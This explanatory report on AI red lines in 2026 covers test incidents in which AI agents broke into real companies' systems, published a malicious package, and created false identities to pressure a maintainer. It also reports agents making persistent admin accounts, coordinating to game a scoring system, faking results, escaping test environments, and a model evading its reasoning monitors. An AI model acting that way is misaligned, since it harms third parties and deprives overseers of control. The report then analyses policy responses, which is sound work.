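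### The breaches at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its models had reached the real systems of three organisations (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

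The three models behaved differently. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

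Anthropic established all this itself, with Irregular's help, so outsiders have to rely on its account. But it had little reason to invent break-ins that the organisations involved could deny. Anthropic said the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, which suggests the damage was small but also means the models got in undetected.

AISI discovered a case in its own testing on 28 July, when a security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

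Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them what they must not do there, and in some runs had given them a faulty task description that made the challenge look impossible. Unsanctioned action occurred in about one run in 12 at AISI and one in 23,500 at Anthropic. Most of that difference probably comes from the conditions.

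AISI couldn't tell when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt for the developers' products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This seems unlikely because AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and Hugging Face reported its intrusion before anyone had linked it to OpenAI.

### Do these attacks meet the Beijing wording?

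The line forbids any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

| Case | What people supplied | What the agents reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step simulation | The target and the goal | A whole simulated network | None possible |
| Hugging Face | A hacking task against other software | Live systems and private code | Stolen data; cost not established |
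| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A hacking exercise, with the internet open by mistake | A live database | Several hundred rows exposed |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The same | 15 real systems | Apparently small |
| AISI's 122 runs | A hacking challenge and open internet | A public software project | None found |

The Hugging Face attack was autonomous in any ordinary sense. People told the agents to break into something, but nobody chose Hugging Face as the target, supplied the login details or approved the steps. OpenAI's staff made the attack possible by removing the filters and running an insecure sandbox, which is a good reason to blame OpenAI but doesn't make the attack less autonomous.

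It is much less clear that the loss was serious. METR did not have a remit to assess the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes systems and files but gives no sums of money. Much of the cost of such a breach comes from cleaning up. As an invented example, if 50 engineers each spent ten working days on it at £800 a day, the bill would be £400,000, but the line sets no threshold for a serious loss. Stolen code and exposed customer data might count as "equivalent harm".

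The line, however, also forbids the ability to cause such losses. The agents got administrator-level access at Hugging Face, a company on which many AI developers depend, and OpenAI concluded that they could modify the company's computing infrastructure. Criminals with the same access could have locked or deleted data and demanded a ransom. This is an inference, because the agents never tried it and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but getting in is usually the hard part of such an attack.

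So OpenAI's agents more likely than not crossed the cyberattack line in July 2026. Anyone who requires proof of a serious loss can reasonably say that no one has provided it. The question is easier to answer by the standard IDAIS favours, because no developer could now convincingly show that a model like these is below the line.

It is harder to say which system crossed the line. METR concluded that the agents did things together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The main chain of break-ins came from copies of one internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5% of the agents. A developer might test one copy, find it below the line, and then run a thousand copies that together cross it. A regulator would therefore need to test models in the numbers people will actually run.

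Most of these cases involved models without their usual filters, which matters a lot for a ban on behaviour but little for a ban on ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their public safeguards would have caught or blocked what happened.

### Does cooperation count as power seeking?

The Beijing line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, so we can count the incidents as breaches without inferring what the agents might have done.

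Sending messages to other agents is a weak example. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and it argues that such communication isn't a problem in itself. Agents that share notes on a task gain some influence over each other, as human colleagues do.

One agent acted as coordinator on the message board, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments there. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating from it. Other agents recruited for the group's experiments, pressing agents with little time left to risk failing their own tasks. At AISI, too, an agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents followed them.

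The agents also took control of machines. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, they obtained administrator rights over OpenAI's internal software store, and one created a lasting account for itself there. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. These are real examples of the spare administrator account imagined earlier, and it is hard to think of a reading of "unduly" that would excuse them. The line doesn't require a system to want power for its own sake, so it can apply even though the agents wanted the access to pass a test and METR saw no sign of a wider ambition in their reasoning about the scoring system.

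At least some of these agents therefore crossed the power-seeking line, though in a fairly minor way compared with what the people who drew it feared. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the case a "major warning shot". METR has also counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes both serious and trivial cases, and it can't show how common the behaviour is without the number of runs.

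It is less clear whether the coordinating agent crossed the line merely by directing others. Hundreds of agents may have worked on its projects, which suggests a lot of influence, but METR warns that the AI it used for the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Most of the assignments were meant to produce a general way to fool the scoring system, and the group still hadn't found one by 13 July.

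## What developers and governments did when a line was reached

A red line does more than a warning only if someone must stop or face a penalty when a system crosses it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the top danger level in its own rules, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Governments had little time left to meet the Global Call's deadline.

### What OpenAI had promised

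The halt described earlier, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applied. At the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than meeting the standard, but they must also sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Locking one hospital's records would fall far short of that threshold.

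OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the same level without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and tell the public. It must also stay more protective than the rival. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

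### From notice to release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. But in its September post, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the attack, so it might well have paused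 even if Astra had been far from the line.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | What it held back | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out Critical for Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard |
| 18 August | A two-week pause in some training | The largest planned run and many Astra workloads | Smaller runs and tests |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Advanced cyber functions, for most customers | The largest run, restarted on 28 August |
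| 3 September | Astra's release | Advanced cyber functions, for most customers | Sales to selected organisations, then to paying users |

Between the first notice and the designation, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. Testers therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

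On 1 September OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the company never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. Two days later it released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

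### Did OpenAI keep its rule?

In its August and September posts, OpenAI kept the two conditions for a Critical cyber model that it wrote in April 2025, and it did not invoke the clause about rivals.

Whether OpenAI kept the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI complied, because it had specified its safeguards by then. If it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule the level out, the record is worse. OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced that day were the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. But on 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and it was still running smaller-scale training. An engineer who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more to stop.

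The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI used the exception it had written for itself, and it alone judged when the exception applied. The company chose the date of the designation, wrote the standard for its safeguards, and decided that they met it. This doesn't show bad faith, since a conscientious company might have done the same, but it does mean that outsiders could not point to a breach at any stage.

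OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, but it began the revision only as Astra reached that level. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old version still applied in late October, after OpenAI had released another model rated Critical. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but a regulator would want to know why a company that foresaw the problem in April 2025 hadn't solved it 16 months later.

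### OpenAI's reasons for release

OpenAI argued that its safeguards covered the two ways Astra could cause severe harm: criminals using it and the model acting without authority. It also wanted defenders to be able to find and fix flaws before attackers did. Under a flat ban on the capability, neither argument would have counted.

The main published figure on misuse is a refusal rate. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger, because OpenAI also filters conversations, watches for suspicious accounts and restricts access to the strongest functions, but it shows why the company could not have relied on refusals alone.

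To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement, but Astra did sometimes attack targets outside its instructions in simulated exercises that the UK's AISI ran.

Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI listed monitors that read the model's written reasoning among the protections for release. Two days later, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could evade the monitors in some tests when instructed to. OpenAI replies that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, so the monitors should have less to catch. That is reasonable if the tests of Astra's obedience are sound. If Astra learned to behave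 well only when it noticed a test, OpenAI would depend most on the monitors in the cases where they are least effective.

The safeguards also had drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company conceded that limiting Astra's cyber functions blocks some legitimate work on defences. It presented the limit as a first stage, with access going to a small group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders. By 5 November OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a new product called GPT-6 Cyber. Unlike the Beijing cyberattack line, the limit controls who may use the ability and for how long.

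### Pauses that no line required

OpenAI stopped more work in September, after a model in training got through a gap in the network controls and reached the internet. It halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome, which cited OpenAI's November account. The company also built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

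The framework's Critical thresholds did not require that halt, because they cover a model's capabilities and the halt was triggered by a model's behavior. If safeguards fail, the framework requires OpenAI only to check the evidence and review the safeguards, so the company went further than its own rule. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

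The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its 18 November account, OpenAI still named GPT-6.1 Astra when it explained that it pauses training or holds models back. Shelving the release is the strictest step OpenAI is known to have taken in 2026, and the reported reason was again the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold.

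Pauses like these can respond to dangers that the drafters of a rule didn't foresee, but the company can end them whenever it likes or not repeat them. OpenAI complained that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position has less reason to pause again, even if it was sincere the first time. A common rule would remove part of the disadvantage, since rivals would have to stop too.

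Outside evaluators have gained slightly more access to AI developers. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed outside experts in the company as evaluators, with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fall short of the pledge, because the evaluators get only the resources each assessment needs.

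The arrangement is still a large improvement on the three days that Apollo had with Astra. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and one of its tasks is to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A regulator could learn a good deal from such a team about whether the company had really halted work on a certain date, but the team has no power to order a halt.

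### Anthropic gives up one limit and keeps two

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, contained something close to a conditional red line. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

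Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone makes the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. That company would be like the laboratory in the earlier two-laboratory example that ends up with nothing because it holds back while its rival crosses the line.

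The argument needs a further assumption when the danger is a catastrophe. Suppose a rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and Anthropic's more careful model has an independent 2% chance (the figures are invented). The total chance is 5% if Anthropic pauses and about 6.9% if it continues. Continuing lowers the total only if Anthropic's research or example brings the rival's chance below about 3%. That might happen, since safety methods spread between companies, but someone has to show that the effect is large enough.

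Critics replied that a pledge to pause is useful because it applies when pausing is hard. Any company can point to a less careful rival, and companies in a close race will rarely have the significant lead that the condition requires. Two companies that are level may therefore both carry on, even if each would gladly stop if the other did too. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, also worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

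Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down since. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The company told TechCrunch that no safety incident had prompted the delay, InfoCom reports. So a company without an unconditional pledge can still hold back, as OpenAI also did in September, but Anthropic gave up a commitment that other people could hold it to.

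In the week the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up two other limits. The company's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, and the department had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

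Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better technology wouldn't remove. On weapons, he argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. Only the surveillance limit resembles a side-constraint. The weapons limit would presumably lapse if the models improved, much like a moratorium. Both limits are narrow and still allow foreign intelligence work and weapons that keep a person in charge.

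The argument about rivals applied here too, because another supplier could take the contract, but Anthropic refused anyway. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately, though it claimed that its terms contained similar limits. Anthropic probably refused in part because a limit on use is much easier to keep than a commitment to pause training. The company knew exactly what the department was asking for, and whether the request crossed its line did not depend on a test or an estimate of risk. By refusing, it also lost only one customer, though a very powerful one, whereas a pause in training would have put the whole business behind its competitors.

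### Governments and the end-of-2026 deadline

The signatories of the Global Call wanted an international agreement on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December governments had started several processes but adopted very few prohibitions.

| Initiative | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Volker Türk's appeal, September | A request for prohibitions | Nobody |
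| US–China dialogue, September | A process | The two governments, politically |
| White House accord, September | A process, with outside assessment | Companies that signed, voluntarily |
| Paris Call, November | A safeguard: shutdown mechanisms | Companies that signed, voluntarily |
| Bridgetown summit, November | A process | Nobody |
| EU bans on fake nudes and child abuse material, December | A prohibition | Providers and deployers, by law |

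Of the international initiatives, only Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council asked directly for red lines, and a High Commissioner can't impose them on states. The United States and China came closer to a practical arrangement. After a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, Axios and Reuters reported in September. The channel doesn't prohibit anything, but it could support a later ban, because a government that has lost control of a dangerous system needs a way to warn its rival without seeming to threaten it.

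The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and sets no level of danger at which the companies must stop. It has probably had some effect on what companies do, since OpenAI described its November agreements with outside evaluators as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

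California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's agreements. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. If the state wins, the case could deter other companies more than any of the declarations, because a court can impose penalties. But a lawsuit comes after an incident, so it is a poor substitute for a red line against irreversible harm.

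The Paris Call contains no prohibition or threshold, since its signatories promised shutdown mechanisms without specifying when to use them. The summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended with António Guterres appealing for a global framework. Under the one-year timetable that Euronews reported, governments would agree on it around November 2027, nearly a year after the Global Call's deadline.

On 30 November, the UK proposed a charter, which will bind no one until governments adopt it. The same day, Amodei called for legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for capability thresholds and limits on how far AI systems may exceed people in intelligence. Those limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow.

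Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of promising no limits at all, which is a little too harsh. A limit that can be raised on good evidence still applies until that evidence exists, provided that somebody other than the company decides whether it is good enough. But as InfoCom points out, OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. It also gave no figure for the first threshold.

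The proposal would have been awkward for OpenAI in September, because the first threshold focuses on monitoring and Astra was a step backwards in monitorability. If the rule had been in force and Astra had been above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to persuade somebody that the model was still monitorable enough, even though it could evade its monitors in some tests.

One sentence in the proposal does read like a red line. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and it thinks every leading laboratory should make the same commitment. The company attached no test to this commitment, so its wording doesn't make clear when OpenAI would have to stop.

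The EU prohibitions that took effect on 2 December apply only to a narrow kind of product. Regulators enforce them, and a company that breaks them can face a large fine. They don't cover self-replication, weapons design or cyberattacks.

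## Objections that red lines are premature, untestable or self-serving

Some critics think governments are right to be slow to adopt red lines. They argue that fixed lines forbid useful work before anyone understands the danger, that nobody can test the claims behind them, or that the companies asking for limits would profit from them.

### Too early or too late

People who build AI have given the most detailed account of the timing objection. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about automated AI research and red lines. Seven worked at one of the five companies classed as leading developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response" if a system crosses it, which is looser than a ban. They asked only about red lines for automated AI research, so the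 study is a poor guide to what the interviewees think about AI help with nerve agents.

Field and colleagues describe their interviewees as "split" on red lines in the abstract and sceptical in the conclusion, and "split" fits their results better. The clearest difference by affiliation was over the danger itself, AI that improves itself. Staff of the leading companies regularly discussed it and mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics were more doubtful. Doubting self-improvement is different from doubting red lines, however, and of the seven people quoted on the drawbacks of red lines, five were current or former staff of the leading companies and none was an academic.

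A forecaster at a non-profit objected that a more concrete red line is more "decoupled" from the danger people worry about. For example, a line drawn in 2025 at AI writing 80% of a company's code would have stopped something fairly ordinary, because Anthropic has since passed that level without finding that AI had doubled its pace of progress. A vaguer line, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", would have left people arguing about what it meant.

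Some interviewees also complained about timing. A former company researcher said that early lines could hold back beneficial work and late ones would be useless. A current company researcher thought any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. The usual suggestions were mandatory reports on how far AI has automated a company's research and more information about models that companies use only in-house. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is partly a defense, since trustworthiness is a large part of what supporters want from it.

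The study has important limits. Ten of the 25 interviewees were recruited through the researchers' contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author devised the themes alone, and Claude sorted people's positions into the categories in the charts, so the counts are rough. The interviews took place before any of the 2026 incidents. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These employees were self-selected and weren't asking for red lines, but many people inside these companies evidently want the government to do more than it does now.

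The complaint that red lines come either too early or too late is a version of the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is as much an argument against waiting as against acting early. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later. A government can repeal an unnecessary ban, but nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Repeal can be very slow, though, as the Delaney Clause showed.

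The Beijing signatories had a partial answer. They wanted scientists to develop tests for each line before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing it. Acting early imposes little burden, because a line at a level no system has reached doesn't yet forbid anything. But this mostly didn't happen. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was still no agreed figure for a "serious" financial loss.

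One way to judge whether a line is premature is to compare the warning time with the time it takes to make a rule. The attack on Hugging Face came only three months after the first complete run of AISI's simulated attack, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. If those periods are typical, anyone who waits for a warning before starting to negotiate will be years late. One pair of dates is weak evidence, though, and the warning time for biological weapons may be longer. Critics would have a good case against a particular line if people outside the developer's control had used systems past that line for a few years and little harm had resulted.

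### Resilience instead of prohibition

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead recommend *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. Examples include early-warning systems and using AI to find flaws in a hospital's software before attackers do. They contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on publishing models' weights.

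Their objection to nonproliferation is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so limits are hard to enforce. Limits also leave fewer companies in the market, which makes it more likely that many products will depend on the same model. If thousands do, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Officials who rely on the limits may also neglect other defences.

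Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But people also disagree about how much danger companies may impose on everyone else. Volker Türk raised that issue in November when he asked, in The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, "who decides what chances we take?"

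In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on models that can help make weapons has the first two. It wouldn't have the third under the Global Call's scheme, because states would sign a treaty and pass national laws. A ban on social scoring would also lack the second, since it restricts the officials who would do the scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge supporters of restrictions to state where the restrictions would end, which a well-drafted red line does and few other proposals do.

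Narayanan and Kapoor's best factual point is that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. In the earlier hospital example, a free download raised the hospitals' yearly losses from £100 million to £300 million. If a rival published an equally capable model six months later, a ban would save £100 million in total. If the hospitals spent those six months fixing their software, so that one attack in 200 succeeded instead of one in 40, their losses would then be £60 million a year instead of £300 million. The repairs would save more than the ban, but the ban would give the hospitals time to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this, since they concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

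Resilience works less well against harm that nobody can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI escaping human control is a speculative risk. They argue that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has behaved reliably in less important ones. The Hugging Face attack counts against this argument, because nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to those computers. But Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve. Some supporters of resilience don't present it as an alternative to control. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, 2026) argues for it alongside risk management in national AI strategy.

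### Which claims people can test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim isn't scientific if no observation could contradict it, and the case for red lines can look like that kind of claim. If a government bans a capability and no disaster follows, supporters can credit the ban. If the government doesn't ban it, they can say that a disaster is still coming or, if one happens, that they were right. In a related objection, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They doubt that evidence will ever settle the disagreement between people who fear catastrophe and people who don't.

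The case for a ban on a capability usually combines three claims, and some are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the capability | One genuine success | Many failures in a test fixed beforehand |
| The capability leads to harm | More harm where the capability has spread | No increase, if the harm is common enough to count |
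| The ban prevents the harm | Less harm than in similar places without a ban | Equal harm, or the capability spreading anyway |

A developer's claim that its model lacks a capability is easy to test in Popper's sense, since one success refutes it. But the test is fair only if the regulator accepts some risk of being wrong. If she can always reply that the testers should have tried harder, no result will count in the developer's favour. She can avoid this by announcing in advance what counts as a pass, for example 299 failed attempts in a row by independent testers using stated tools. Ahn, who defends absolute prohibitions, concedes that nobody can apply words like "harm" and "human control" mechanically, and wants to break them down into verifiable rules.

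The claim that a release adds harm can be tested when the harm is common. In the hospital example, ordinary attackers succeed twice a year on average, and supporters of a ban expect a free download to add ten break-ins a year. If they are right, there is about a 2% chance of five or fewer break-ins in the next year. If the download makes no difference, there is about a 2% chance of six or more. One year's count would therefore be good evidence of who was right, provided that hospitals' defences and reporting stayed the same.

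Researchers can't estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe by counting past disasters. A capability with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Researchers have to examine the steps that could lead to the disaster instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining capability tests with evidence about attackers and the damage they could do, and notes that no generally accepted thresholds exist yet.

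On Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of speculative risk, the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is testable in principle, which weakens the objection. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise reduce uncertainty about whether AI might catastrophically pursue goals its makers didn't intend, though they still expect the two camps to interpret the results differently.

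Testing whether a ban prevents harm requires a comparison with places that don't have it. The EU's new ban on nudification apps offers a fairly good chance to do this. Suppose reports of fake nudes fell by 60% in the EU and by 20% in similar countries without a ban (both figures are invented). The ban probably wouldn't account for the whole 60%, because some of the fall would have happened anyway. A worldwide ban would leave no country to compare. Researchers could still test whether it delayed the spread of the capability, but a lack of disasters would prove little.

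Opponents of bans also make untestable claims. If a ban holds, nobody will observe the great benefits they say it sacrificed, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there is no reliable way to quantify those benefits. Bans that rest on dignity mostly avoid the problem, because their supporters don't need to claim that the ban prevents harm.

### Who would gain from red lines

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of self-interest in a post on 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He says the two companies are so far ahead that they can slow down without anybody's permission, and he suspects they want rules so that they can form a cartel and police their competitors. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry comes to control the rules that govern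 it. Sacks was answering Amodei's and Altman's calls to "pace the frontier", not the Global Call, but his argument applies to any limit that leading companies support.

AI companies have opportunities to influence regulation. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed it over lunch with technology executives at a summit to which France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers can't, and that open-source models may be the most serious long-term competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face.

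Whether a red line would favour the leading companies depends on its form. A flat ban on a capability restricts them first, because they are the first to reach it, and they cannot buy an exemption. They can more easily turn an exception for adequate safeguards to their advantage, since rich companies can pay for the safeguards and help to write the standard. OpenAI can afford its extra monitoring, but a small rival may not be able to. The objection is strongest in the case of developers who publish their models' weights. They cannot control the copies, so even a moderate safeguard requirement could amount to a ban. One such developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, has nonetheless signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

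The individual signatories include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. SpaceDaily's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also mentions Microsoft staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not signed as organisations. Signing committed these people to very little, since the campaign endorses no particular line. But the list also includes Gary Marcus, who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, so it would be strange to call the campaign industry marketing, even if a sceptic could say that warnings about dangerous AI advertise how powerful the companies' products are.

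The US government instead promotes the "Carolina Principles", under which states would forgo new AI laws and write rules only for "novel" uses, according to cash.ch's *KI könnte gemäss Vereinten Nationen Existenz der Menschheit gefährden*.

Critics on the left are more worried that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI for ignoring jobs, inequality and other social effects. Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from the member states' representatives. The criticism applies only partly to the Global Call, whose ten examples include surveillance, the impersonation of humans and the sexual abuse of children, but not jobs or inequality. Schwab and colleagues also point out that mass surveillance is missing from the six areas on which the campaign's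 workshops converged.

Companies also gain when no rules bind them. Türk said in September that the longer regulation takes, the more the big technology companies benefit, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН*. Google reversed its internal ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause a year later. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, more than 160 Google employees and 40 at OpenAI quickly signed a letter supporting it, and the total later passed a thousand, according to the Global Call's organisers. People who suspect companies of wanting red lines out of self-interest therefore have to explain why companies keep weakening their own.

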